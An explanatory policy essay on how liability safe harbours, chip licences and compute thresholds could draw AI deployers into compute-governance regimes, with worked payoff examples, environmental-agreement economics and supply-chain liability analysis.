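# Liability rules and safe harbours as incentives to join AI compute governance

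## What a liability safe harbour in compute governance is

Compute governance means steering AI development or use by controlling, metering or monitoring the chips and data centres that AI runs on. A safe harbour is a rule that removes or limits a party's liability as long as that party meets stated conditions. When the two are combined, a deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system into operation) accepts limits on its computing in exchange for owing less if the system causes harm.

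A city might use an AI agent, which carries out many steps on its own, to distribute electricity across its grid. The agent runs on chips that work only under a signed licence. The licence names the model and sets a computing budget and start and end dates, and the chips stop when the budget or the time runs out. Residents have a formal way to get the agent halted. Before the agent starts, the city posts a liability bond of, say, $5 million, which it forfeits if an independent process finds that the agent caused harm. The city then owes nothing more, however large the damage, provided the run stayed within the licensed limits. If the run exceeded them, the city faces ordinary liability with no ceiling.

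The dollar figure is only an illustration. The design comes from *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a mathematical model of how the people affected by an AI agent could govern it. It protects runs that stay inside an authorised envelope, which limits the model, computing budget, time and tools. Chandra and colleagues rate municipal and grid allocation a strong fit because the people affected form a definable community, mistakes are reversible, the agent's impact grows with its computing, residents disagree about whether it should run, and someone can check afterwards whether the grid stayed up. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the design because they want a hard safety limit to override public support in those cases. Their halt is a pause followed by a review, because an instant kill switch would deter deployers and opponents could abuse it.

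### Why computing power is a usable handle

Chandra and colleagues build on the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling. A 20,000-chip cluster of that period would have drawn more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others by cutting its network or power, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset. Officials can also count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. The concentrated supply chain makes governance easier too. In 2024 TSMC alone made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography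 machines that only ASML could supply.

This argument is strongest for training runs and for services with very many users, and much weaker for a city with one agent. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, and once a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) are public, anyone with that much hardware can run it. They expect compute governance to work less well on small deployments for this reason.

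Chandra and colleagues assume that the tokens, running time and tool calls of one deployed agent can be metered and withheld, as computing can be. This is true on chips that already belong to the regime. But a city that disliked the terms could rent a few dozen chips elsewhere, and nobody watching power lines or satellite images would notice. So a deployer of this size needs a reason to join, and the regime offers to limit its liability.

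### The instruments, and the thresholds now in law

Proposals for compute governance draw mainly on four instruments:

- A training-compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations.
- Customer checks oblige cloud providers to establish who is renting large amounts of computing and, in some versions, to report them to the government.
- A chip licence is a signed authorisation, with a budget and an expiry date, without which the chip will not run.
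- Attestation is cryptographically signed evidence of what a chip ran or how much computing it did.

Legislators have enacted thresholds, but customer checks have faced more setbacks in the United States. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 on foreign customers' training runs, but the Trump administration later revoked one of the two executive orders behind it (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). Licences and attestation depend on hardware that Chandra and colleagues themselves describe as at the prototype stage.

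The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks (European Commission, *General FAQ*), and may argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the class. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines that hold it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can also add a model below the threshold to the class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must change the threshold when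 technical progress makes that necessary.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new covered model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable public safety authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law has been in force since January 2026. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's comparable act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

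A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European presumption but outside the Californian law. The difference hardly matters for the city, because both thresholds trigger duties for the developer, the organisation that trains the model, and neither applies to a city that only uses someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a city that fine-tuned the model would normally become its provider only if the fine-tuning took more than a third as much computing as the original training.

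SB 53 also covers a different kind of harm from the bargain with the city. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The bargain covers smaller, reversible harms, for which ordinary liability law determines who pays.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

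Suppose the agent cuts power to a clinic overnight and the clinic's refrigerated medicines spoil.

To win a negligence claim, the clinic must show that the city owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. The clinic has a good case if the city gave the agent control of live switches without the trial period a careful utility would have insisted on, but the claim fails if the city did everything a careful utility would do, even though the clinic's loss is the same.

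Under strict liability, the clinic need only show that the activity caused its loss, however careful the defendant was. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives, and a legislature could extend it to autonomous control of a power grid.

Product liability applies to whoever made or sold a defective product. If the agent cut the power because of a flaw in how its software reads meter data, the clinic can sue the software company without suing the city. Depending on the country and the type of defect, the standard may be strict liability or something close to negligence.

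Which of these will govern most AI cases is unsettled. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, listed the choice between strict and fault-based liability for AI as an open question. The choice is difficult partly because several organisations shape the same system. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, to trace responsibility through the choices each organisation made, from the objective the developer set to the monitoring after release. Hilbert thinks existing legal principles can do most of this, though courts don't have to follow his framework.

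### Four forms of protection

A safe harbour can change the outcome of the clinic's case in four ways. Suppose the outage cost the clinic and its neighbours $40 million, and that without protection the city would have to pay all of it.

Immunity means that a city that met the conditions owes nothing, and a court can often dismiss the claim early, before either side has spent much on lawyers. A cap on damages lets the claim proceed but limits the payment, here to $5 million, so the victims bear the other $35 million. With an affirmative defence, the city also owes nothing, but only if it raises the defence and proves that it met the conditions. Otherwise it owes the full $40 million.

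A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is the mildest of the four. Once the city shows that it met the conditions, the court presumes at first that the city was careful. The clinic may still offer evidence that the city was careless, and if the court accepts it, the clinic recovers everything.

The value of each form of safe harbour depends on the kind of liability it modifies. A presumption of reasonable care helps a defendant against a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the defendant took care. A liability cap works against both. If lawmakers moved AI harms from negligence to strict liability, an existing presumption would therefore lose its value even if its wording stayed the same.

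Chandra and colleagues chose the cap, but their version is unusual in two ways. First, the deployer loses the entire bond whenever a finding of harm survives challenge and appeal, so the cap works more like a fixed charge for causing harm than a ceiling. A $50,000 loss costs the city the same $5 million as a $40 million one. Second, the money goes only to harmed people who had contributed to the side that wanted the agent stopped. A clinic that had supported the agent, or had taken no part, would get nothing from the bond, and it would have no further claim on the city because the run stayed inside the envelope. This rule preserves the model's incentives by giving supporters no reason to pose as objectors, but courts and legislatures seem unlikely to accept it as a way to treat injured people.

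### Victims and the state

Victims can sue a company for damages to compensate them for harm it caused. The state can also penalise the company for breaking a rule, even when nobody has been harmed. A safe harbour may protect the company from only one of these liabilities.

California's SB 53 contains a kind of safe harbour, but a narrow one. Only large developers face the act's penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect them. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow that rule, and does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. This protects the developer only from penalties sought by the Attorney General. Another clause in the text that AGORA reproduces provides that the act's duties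 do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law, so a victim can still sue a fully compliant developer under that law.

The European arrangement resembles a liability safe harbour in that providers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following a code of practice. The European Commission says its guidelines apply only to that Act, not to other Union law.

Chandra and colleagues do not draw this distinction. Their model has a single quantity, external liability, which falls to zero inside the envelope, and they do not say whether it includes fines. A deployer's lawyers would want to know that before signing anything, and so would the clinic's, for the opposite reason. When NTIA asked for public comments, few respondents discussed safe harbours. Some of them doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause, while a number favoured protecting researchers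 who test those systems in good faith.

### What decides whether the bargain works

Chandra and colleagues describe three routes into their regime: a legal mandate, a cooperative whose members want collective control anyway, and a laboratory's internal checkpoint. A deployer under a mandate has to join with or without a liability cap, and the cooperative would probably have joined regardless. The cap changes who joins only when a deployer is free to stay out and would otherwise have done so.

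The city is an awkward example because it may face little liability outside the regime. Many American states already cap or bar claims against their municipalities, and a city with that protection gains little from a safe harbour. A private company running the same agent faces more liability, though how much more is changing. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A bipartisan group of senators wants to go further and impose civil and criminal liability for misuse on makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Of the two proposals, only the senators' would directly increase the liability outside the regime for a deployer that did not build its own model.

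In the sequence Chandra and colleagues describe, an outside body certifies the maximum computing the agent may ever use, and the deployer commits to the levels of public support at which the agent starts and stops. They point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is in practice the governing authority, and they name a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives as possible holders.

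## Working out when a deployer will join

A deployer that is free to choose will join a compute-governance regime only if it expects to do better by joining than by staying out. Chandra and colleagues say their safe harbour makes joining rational in this sense. Their paper provides most of what is needed to check this claim, but it leaves out what the deployer could earn by staying out.

### How residents authorise or halt an agent

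The model divides time into periods, each as long as one chip licence. In every period, each resident can contribute money either towards running the agent or towards halting it. The regime must be able to confirm that every contributor is a distinct human, and the agent itself cannot contribute. At the deadline each side gets a score:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions on that side. The formula comes from quadratic funding, a method of dividing money among public projects that favours many small donations over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters score (5 × √4)² = 100 and the objector scores 36, even though the objector contributed more than all the supporters together.

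The agent may start if it has a current safety certification, the supporters' score reaches a quorum, and their lead over the objectors reaches a start margin. It needs only a smaller lead, the halt margin, to keep running, so that small changes of opinion don't keep switching it on and off.

Suppose the start margin is 50 and the halt margin is 30. The lead of 64 in the example is enough to start the agent. If everyone repeats their contribution in the next period and a second objector adds 4 units, the objectors' score rises to (6 + 2)² = 64. The lead falls to 36, which is too small to start the agent but large enough to keep it running. If a third objector adds a single unit, the lead falls to 19 and the agent halts. In a community this small, a deployer can lose its permission because two more people object.

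Authorisation releases a computing budget that grows with the supporters' lead, up to the certified maximum.

### What the deployer earns and pays

In slightly simplified notation, the deployer's payoff is

u = D(π − ΛH) − X(1 − E) − k

- D is 1 if the residents authorise the agent and 0 if they don't.
- π is the operating benefit, meaning what the deployer gains from running the agent.
- Λ is the liability bond.
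- H is 1 if a finding of harm survives challenge and appeal, and 0 otherwise.
- X is the liability the deployer faces outside the regime, with no ceiling.
- E is 1 if the run stays within the authorised envelope and 0 if it doesn't.
- k is the cost of posting the bond, such as the interest the deployer gives up on the money.

A deployer that has authorisation and stays within the envelope earns π − k if the agent causes no harm and π − Λ − k if it does. If the run exceeds the envelope and causes harm, the deployer forfeits the bond and owes X as well.

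The bond also affects D, because residents decide partly on how they expect the agent to behave, and Chandra and colleagues treat a large bond as a sign that the deployer is confident. A deployer that posts a larger bond has more to lose but may therefore get permission more easily. The deployer's track record also affects what residents expect, because they can see how earlier periods turned out.

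The payoff applies only to agents within the model's scope. Besides meeting the conditions that made the city's grid agent a strong fit, an agent must operate repeatedly, and the affected community must have the standing to authorise it. Chandra and colleagues also give a strong rating to agents that run shared scientific computing, maintain open-source software, or manage the treasury of an organisation whose members pool their money and govern it together. They reject weapons and general-purpose consumer chatbots, which have no bounded community and could contribute to a catastrophe. They also reject personal assistants, because these serve one person and nobody else can vote.

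This scope excludes many of the commercial products whose makers would care most about liability. It still covers, for example, a company that runs a city's grid agent under contract, because that company answers to a definable group of residents and has a business reason to compare the two options.

### Testing the claim that joining is rational

Chandra and colleagues prove three main results, all about residents. Under the model's assumptions, residents contribute only to the side they prefer, they do best to contribute as soon as they arrive, and the agent gets its authorisation exactly when support is broad and strong enough. They do not prove that a deployer prefers joining. They make that claim in the text around the payoff formula, and it depends on the cap replacing unlimited liability.

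As printed, the formula makes joining look better than it is. It multiplies the operating benefit by D, so a deployer that runs its agent without seeking authorisation gets no operating benefit. The deployer also pays X even if the agent harms no one. Its payoff is therefore −X, and joining would be better for nearly any agent.

X could stand for the deployer's expected liability, which would deal with the second problem. The missing profit is harder to justify. Leaving it out would be correct if no suitable chip ran without a licence, because an unauthorised agent could not then operate. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, another mathematical paper from 2026, describes a market of this kind. A licence in this market sets the highest price a model provider may charge, given the evidence about its model. A provider enters if the best licence it can choose has an expected value above the entry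 fee, and the formula assigns a value of zero to staying out.

In that market the regulator controls entry, so a provider cannot profit by staying out. The contractor with the grid agent can, because it can rent ordinary chips elsewhere and keep the profit. A test of the safe harbour has to include that profit.

### A comparison with an explicit outside option

The figures in this comparison are hypothetical and do not come from Chandra and colleagues. They cover one licence period for the contractor.

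| | Outside the regime | Inside the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the agent runs | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance that the agent may run | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of serious harm if it runs | 2% | 1% |
| Amount at stake for the contractor | $400 million | $50 million |
| Chance of having to pay after harm | 50% | 100% |
| Cost of posting the bond | none | $1 million |
| Expected payoff | $6 million | $7.55 million |

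Outside, the contractor expects to pay 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 million = $4 million, which leaves $6 million of its profit. Inside, it has a 90% chance of earning $10 million less an expected bond loss of $0.5 million, and it pays the $1 million whether or not the residents agree:

0.9 × (10 − 0.01 × 50) − 1 = 7.55

The contractor is $1.55 million better off if it joins. The example assumes that joining halves the risk of harm, because the licence limits the agent's tools and running time and residents can halt it. It also assumes that the regime detects every harm and that the contractor has $400 million to lose.

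The general rule is easier to use if everything the contractor gives up by joining goes on one side. Let a be the chance of authorisation, p₀ and p₁ the chance of harm outside and inside, q the chance of having to pay after harm outside, and L the size of that payment. The deployer joins if

p₀qL > (1 − a)π + ap₁Λ + k

The left side of this participation condition is the contractor's exposure if it doesn't join, here $4 million. The right side is the cost of joining, here $2.45 million. That consists of $1 million in expected profit lost because the residents may refuse, $0.45 million in expected bond payments, and $1 million to post the bond.

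Each percentage point added to q, the chance of having to pay, raises the contractor's expected liability outside by $80,000. Joining and staying out are equally profitable when 8q = 2.45, so the contractor earns more by joining only if q is above about 31%. At 30%, it would earn $7.6 million outside and would stay there.

Chandra and colleagues concede the general point, writing that the safe harbour "presupposes a liability regime with teeth outside the envelope" and that without one only the cooperative route is left. The example also shows that liability can be real but too weak to make joining worthwhile. On these figures, a contractor with a one-in-four chance of paying $400 million after a disaster still does better outside the envelope.

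A subsidy could make up the difference. If the contractor has a 20% chance of having to pay, it earns $8.4 million by staying outside and would need another $850,000 to join. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a foundation or a public computing pool could supply extra computing to authorised agents. The contractor would receive it only in the 90% of cases where residents agree, so it would have to be worth about $940,000 to the contractor each time.

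### What else changes the answer

The chance of refusal matters more than the bond in this example. With the other figures unchanged, the contractor does better by staying out if the chance of authorisation falls below about 74%. Refusal also costs more when the agent earns more. If the profit were $30 million instead of $10 million, the contractor would expect to make $26 million outside the regime and $25.55 million inside it, so it would stay out. A regime with uncertain permission therefore tends to lose the most profitable agents first, unless their potential liability is also larger.

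The analysis so far assumes that the contractor accepts a refusal and leaves the agent switched off. If it can still rent chips elsewhere, it may apply, be turned down and run the agent anyway. If its liability outside the regime is no worse after a refusal, the payoff from applying rises to $8.15 million, and applying is the better choice whenever the chance of having to pay is above about 20%. The regime would therefore attract more applicants if refused deployers could ignore it, but the residents' vote would no longer stop the agent from running. A court might well treat the refusal as evidence of carelessness, which would restore some of its deterrent effect.

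The condition also affects which agents join. If joining always halves the risk of harm, an agent with a 2% risk if it stays out will join, but one with a risk below about 1.1% won't, because its exposure is too small to justify the cost. A regulator would most like to control the riskier agents, but their victims are also the most likely to need compensation, which the safe harbour limits.

On the base figures, victims are slightly better off if the contractor joins. If it stays out, the agent causes $8 million of expected harm and the contractor pays for half, leaving $4 million uncompensated. If it joins, expected harm falls to $3.6 million and the bond covers at most $0.45 million, leaving at least $3.15 million uncompensated. This improvement depends on the lower risk. If the agent were equally dangerous either way, victims would bear at least $6.3 million after the contractor joined,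 and the contractor would still join because its payoff would fall only to $7.1 million. A deployer's willingness to join is therefore not evidence that the arrangement benefits anyone else.

All these figures are for a contractor that cares only about its average profit. The contractor is almost as likely to have to pay something inside (0.9%) as outside (1%), but the payment outside is eight times as large. A company that feared bankruptcy would accept a lower average profit to avoid the risk of the larger payment, so it might join even at a 25% chance of having to pay.

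*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for data protection. An organisation can spend 100 million rupees a year on complying with the law, or risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, breaking the law costs 525 million rupees on average, so the organisation complies. It would comply at any chance above 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

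Those figures are illustrative too, and the result depends heavily on the 15%. The contractor's combined chance of causing harm and having to pay for it is only 1%. At that rate the data organisation would break the law, because it would expect to lose only 35 million rupees by doing so.

### Agreements made under threat of regulation

Economists have studied a similar choice among polluters, who may agree to cut emissions because a law might otherwise force them to. Much of the later work refers to a model by Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in which a regulator negotiates with a single firm, or with one representative of an industry, over how much pollution to cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with a probability that neither side can influence.

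The working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) finds that, for a single firm, some agreement always exists that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally agrees to larger cuts in pollution when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the firm may agree to the cut that is best for society, but in the model it won't always do so.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, explain that an agreement is always possible in a model of this type because each further unit of pollution costs more to remove than the last. Suppose that removing n units costs the firm n², and that a law requiring 10 units has a 50% chance of passing. Without an agreement, the firm has a 50% chance of paying 100, or 50 on average, so it will accept any target up to about 7 units. The regulator can expect 5 units on average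 from the law, so it would be happy with 6 for certain. An agreement also spares the regulator the effort of getting the law passed.

With a 10% chance of a law, the firm would still accept about 3 units, and the regulator would expect only 1 without a deal, so a weak threat leads to a weak agreement. Segerson and Miceli's regulator can get this agreement because it can ask for less until the firm says yes. The contractor refuses to join below 31% because the terms it faces are fixed.

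A compute regulator could also ask for less. At a 10% chance of having to pay, the contractor's outside exposure is $800,000. If the bond were $20 million, posting it cost $400,000, and the residents authorised the agent 98% of the time, joining would cost $796,000 in total and the contractor would just about join. But residents who refuse only one application in fifty have little control over the agent. A regulator that judged the scheme by its number of members would count this as a success, even though the scheme would have lost most of its governance.

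In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the first small cut in pollution costs the firm almost nothing, so there is always some target it will accept. Joining a compute regime, however, may require new chips, audits and legal work before the first run. If those fixed costs exceed the deployer's liability exposure outside the regime, no set of terms will attract it without a subsidy.

The assumption that nobody can influence the threat of a law is also doubtful. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can make a law more likely and the firm can clean up a little in advance. The firm's early effort leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator pushes less hard for one and the firm gets an easier agreement. Society ends up worse off than if the firm had waited. By the same logic, a deployer that introduced modest logging and audits of its own could weaken the case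 for the liability law that would have made the regime worth joining.

Lobbying can also change the threat of legislation. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, environmental and industry groups compete to influence the legislature, and their efforts determine how likely the law is to pass. An agreement that improves welfare still emerges, which is encouraging for the basic idea, though the benefit again depends on terms that the parties can adjust.

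Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study farmers whose runoff pollutes the same body of water. The regulator promises not to intervene if the water meets a standard and threatens to tax the farmers if it doesn't. The threat alone can make farmers meet the standard at the lowest total cost, without anyone paying the tax. Segerson and Wu compare this to the negligence rule. The safe harbour has the same structure, with the authorised envelope as the standard.

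The results also depend on which period the tax covers. If it applies only to future pollution, the farmers may settle into an outcome where they miss the standard or where some do the work for others. If it also covers the period in which they missed the standard, the regulator can design it so that meeting the standard at the lowest cost is the only stable outcome. Ordinary liability resembles the second kind of tax because courts award damages for past harm. A new liability law is a weaker threat if it would cover only harm after its passage, since a deployer can put off joining until the law passes and pay nothing under it for earlier harm.

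These results are theoretical, but some real agreements have followed threats of a tax. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) reports that the German energy sector made voluntary commitments when it faced a possible carbon tax, and that Norwegian packaging agreements followed the threat of a tax on packaging materials. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

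When the threat covers a whole industry, a firm may hope that others will do enough to avert it. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units and earn $100. The regulator will tax both firms unless they cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If both cut 2 units, each earns $96. If only one cuts, it must cut 4 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

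Each firm would prefer the other to do the work, but $84 is better than $64, so one of them cooperates and the industry meets the target. With more than two firms, the model generally predicts that some join and the rest benefit from their effort. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because too few firms make the cuts.

A safe harbour mostly avoids this problem, because a company outside the regime remains liable for harm from its own agent no matter how many others have joined. The problem would return if legislators agreed to delay a new liability law as long as enough companies took part. Companies outside the regime would then benefit from the delay without posting a bond or giving residents a vote.

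## Deciding who is liable along the compute supply chain

The contractor in the last example joined because it expected to owe $4 million if it stayed out, on the assumption that it alone would pay for any harm its agent caused. Usually several companies contribute to such a harm, and the law can divide liability among them or assign all of it to one. A contractor that expects someone else to pay gains little from a safe harbour, so lawmakers need to settle who is liable before they decide how much protection to offer.

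### Tracing one power cut back to the chip maker

Suppose the $40 million outage that spoiled the clinic's medicines began when an employee in the city's control room told the grid agent to keep an overloaded line below its limit. The agent cut power to a block that its records listed as empty offices, but the clinic had moved in the previous spring.

The employee, who is the agent's user, gave an ordinary instruction. She could have prevented the loss only if the software had shown her which buildings it was about to disconnect. She couldn't pay $40 million, and employers generally answer for mistakes their staff make at work, so a claim against her would in effect be a claim against the city.

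The contractor, as deployer, was in the best position to know about the clinic. It supplied the building records and let the agent operate live switches without asking anyone. Having a person watch the agent might not have helped much. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that monitoring may fail when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at superhuman speed and scale. But the contractor could have put some switches out of the agent's reach. It could also pay damages, if it has the $400 million from the earlier example.

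The developer had never heard of the clinic, but it may have known from its own tests that the model tends to act on old records without checking them. It could have fixed this for every customer at once, or at least warned them. A large AI company could pay $40 million, but the publisher of a free model might have no money.

The compute provider, which rents out the chips, would have seen a few dozen busy processors and a paid invoice. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think providers can probably tell from billing and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing it uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't currently check what went into a model or which safety tests someone ran on it. This provider probably has plenty of money, and it could have stopped the agent within minutes if someone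 had told it about the clinic.

The chip maker sold its product long before these events and had no control over its use. Chips designed to stop working when their licence expires would change that slightly. If such a chip failed to stop, and the agent cut the power an hour after the licence expired, the company that made the licensing hardware could have prevented the whole loss by making hardware that worked.

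Companies towards the far end of the chain therefore know less about the particular risk but can often pay more. A victim's lawyer will look for the company with the most money, which may be the one that could have done least to prevent the harm. One company may also fill several of the five roles. Google, for instance, designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them. Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, so that an AI company can't avoid the duties by calling its use internal.

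### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the contractor could halve a 2% chance of the $40 million outage by spending $200,000 to check its building records. The check would reduce expected harm by $400,000, so it is worth doing.

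Suppose the developer could achieve the same reduction by retraining the model for $3 million. That would be a waste for one city, but if the developer supplies 50 cities with similar risks, retraining costs $60,000 per city and the developer is the cheapest avoider. Who the cheapest avoider is depends on whether the fault is local, like a missing clinic, or common to every copy of the model, like a tendency to rely on old records. A court can investigate this after the event, at some expense, but legislators have to choose in advance for a whole class of cases. For deployed agents, they could reasonably choose either party.

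Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why the standard of liability matters as well as who is liable. Under negligence, a careful contractor owes nothing however many hours its agent runs. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm the agent causes despite that care, which gives it a reason to run the agent less. A licence with a computing budget limits those hours directly, so it reduces the need for strict liability.

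Dividing strict liability between companies can weaken each one's incentive to take precautions. If a precaution costs the contractor $300,000 and reduces expected harm by $400,000, it is worth taking from society's point of view. But a contractor that owes only 60% of the damages would save just $240,000, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. A negligence rule avoids this problem when courts set the standard of care correctly. If the developer was careful and the contractor skipped the precaution, the contractor is liable for the whole expected loss of $800,000, which it could have avoided by spending $300,000.

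### Shared liability and a capped defendant

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect their full damages from any one liable party, which must then recover the other parties' shares from them. This protects the clinic if the contractor goes bankrupt. But a cloud company found 5% responsible might have to pay the entire $40 million, which is why many American states have restricted the rule.

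If one defendant's liability is capped, the victims may seek the shortfall from another. Suppose a court finds the contractor 60% responsible and the developer 40%, making their shares $24 million and $16 million. If the contractor belongs to a regime that caps its payment at $5 million, the victims will ask the developer for the remaining $35 million, which is $19 million more than its share.

If the developer can recover that $19 million from the contractor, the cap protects the contractor from the victims' claims but not from the developer's. If the law blocks the developer's claim, the developer pays for the contractor's mistakes, and it will charge members of the regime more or refuse to supply them. The law could instead limit the victims' claim against the developer to $16 million, but the victims would then collect $21 million and bear the other $19 million themselves.

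American courts face the same choice when one of several defendants settles early. In *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994), which concerned a crane accident at sea, the Supreme Court held the remaining defendant liable only in proportion to its own fault. That rule is easier to defend for a settlement, because the injured party agreed to settle, than for a safe harbour that the clinic never accepted. The payoff formula of Chandra and colleagues includes only one defendant, so it cannot be used to make this choice. A statute that caps liability needs to specify what happens to claims between companies.

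### Channelling everything to one party

Lawmakers can avoid these disputes by channelling, which makes one party liable to victims for the whole harm and frees the others. Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and victims generally can't sue the companies that built the reactor. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and the suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. But a careless supplier pays nothing unless its contract with the operator requires it to.

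If lawmakers channelled liability for the grid agent to the contractor, the contractor's exposure outside the regime would stay at $4 million and it would join. If they channelled liability to the developer, the contractor would have no exposure, so the cap would be worthless to the contractor, which knows the local grid best. The nuclear treaties apply to a licensed operator at a fixed site, whereas a deployer renting chips by the hour is much harder to find and to hold to its obligations. That is an argument for channelling liability to the developer, but doing so would require a different safe harbour that the developer has a reason to seek.

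### Moving the cost by contract

Companies can also shift liability among themselves. AI suppliers already offer some indemnities, which are promises to repay another company's losses. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot services against certain copyright claims. Cloud contracts, by contrast, tend to limit what the provider owes its customer, often to about a year's fees.

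An indemnity reduces the contractor's exposure without making anyone safer. On the figures in the last section, joining cost the contractor $2.45 million. If the bond still falls entirely on the contractor, its decision changes as follows:

| Who pays outside the regime | Contractor's expected liability outside | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor pays everything | $4 million | Yes |
| The contractor pays a 60% share | $2.4 million | No, by a narrow margin |
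| The developer repays half of what the contractor owes | $2 million | No |
| The developer pays everything | Nothing | No |

The contractor stays out of the safe harbour once other companies bear more than about 39% of its liability. A regulator who considered only the $400 million at stake would badly overestimate how many deployers wanted the safe harbour.

The developer may want the contractor to join the regime even when the contractor has no reason to. Suppose the developer has promised to repay everything the contractor owes, including a forfeited bond. The contractor then expects to earn $10 million outside the regime and $8 million inside. But the developer expects to pay $4 million if the contractor stays out and only $0.45 million if it joins. The developer could offer to take $2.5 million off the price of the model if the contractor joins, and both would be better off.

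This is an instance of Ronald Coase's argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that parties who can bargain easily will reach the efficient arrangement whoever is liable at first. The bargain fails if the safe harbour protects only the contractor and victims can still sue the developer directly. Bargaining is also impossible when a contractor downloads a free model, because there is no price to negotiate. Where indemnities are common, a regime would do better to recruit developers, who can make joining a condition of the indemnity.

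### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A contractor that builds a grid agent around someone else's model is a manufacturer, and so is the maker of a defective component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back into service also counts as a manufacturer. A city that only uses the finished agent does not, and its liability depends on national law.

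The directive would do little for the clinic. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it doesn't cover the spoiled medicines. A patient injured when their breathing machine stopped at home could claim.

That patient would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes the defect easier to prove. The court must presume a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It must also presume one if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Breaching the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could trigger the presumption once they apply, but breaching a compute licence would not,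 because the licence is voluntary.

Complying with a safety rule doesn't make a manufacturer immune, although breaking one weakens its position. Member states can't add that immunity themselves, because the directive bars both contracts and national law from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person under it. The 1985 directive let member states cap total liability for identical products with the same defect, but the new one removed that option. A member state therefore couldn't offer the contractor a $5 million cap on claims by injured patients. It could still cap the clinic's claim for its medicines, or a negligence claim against the city.

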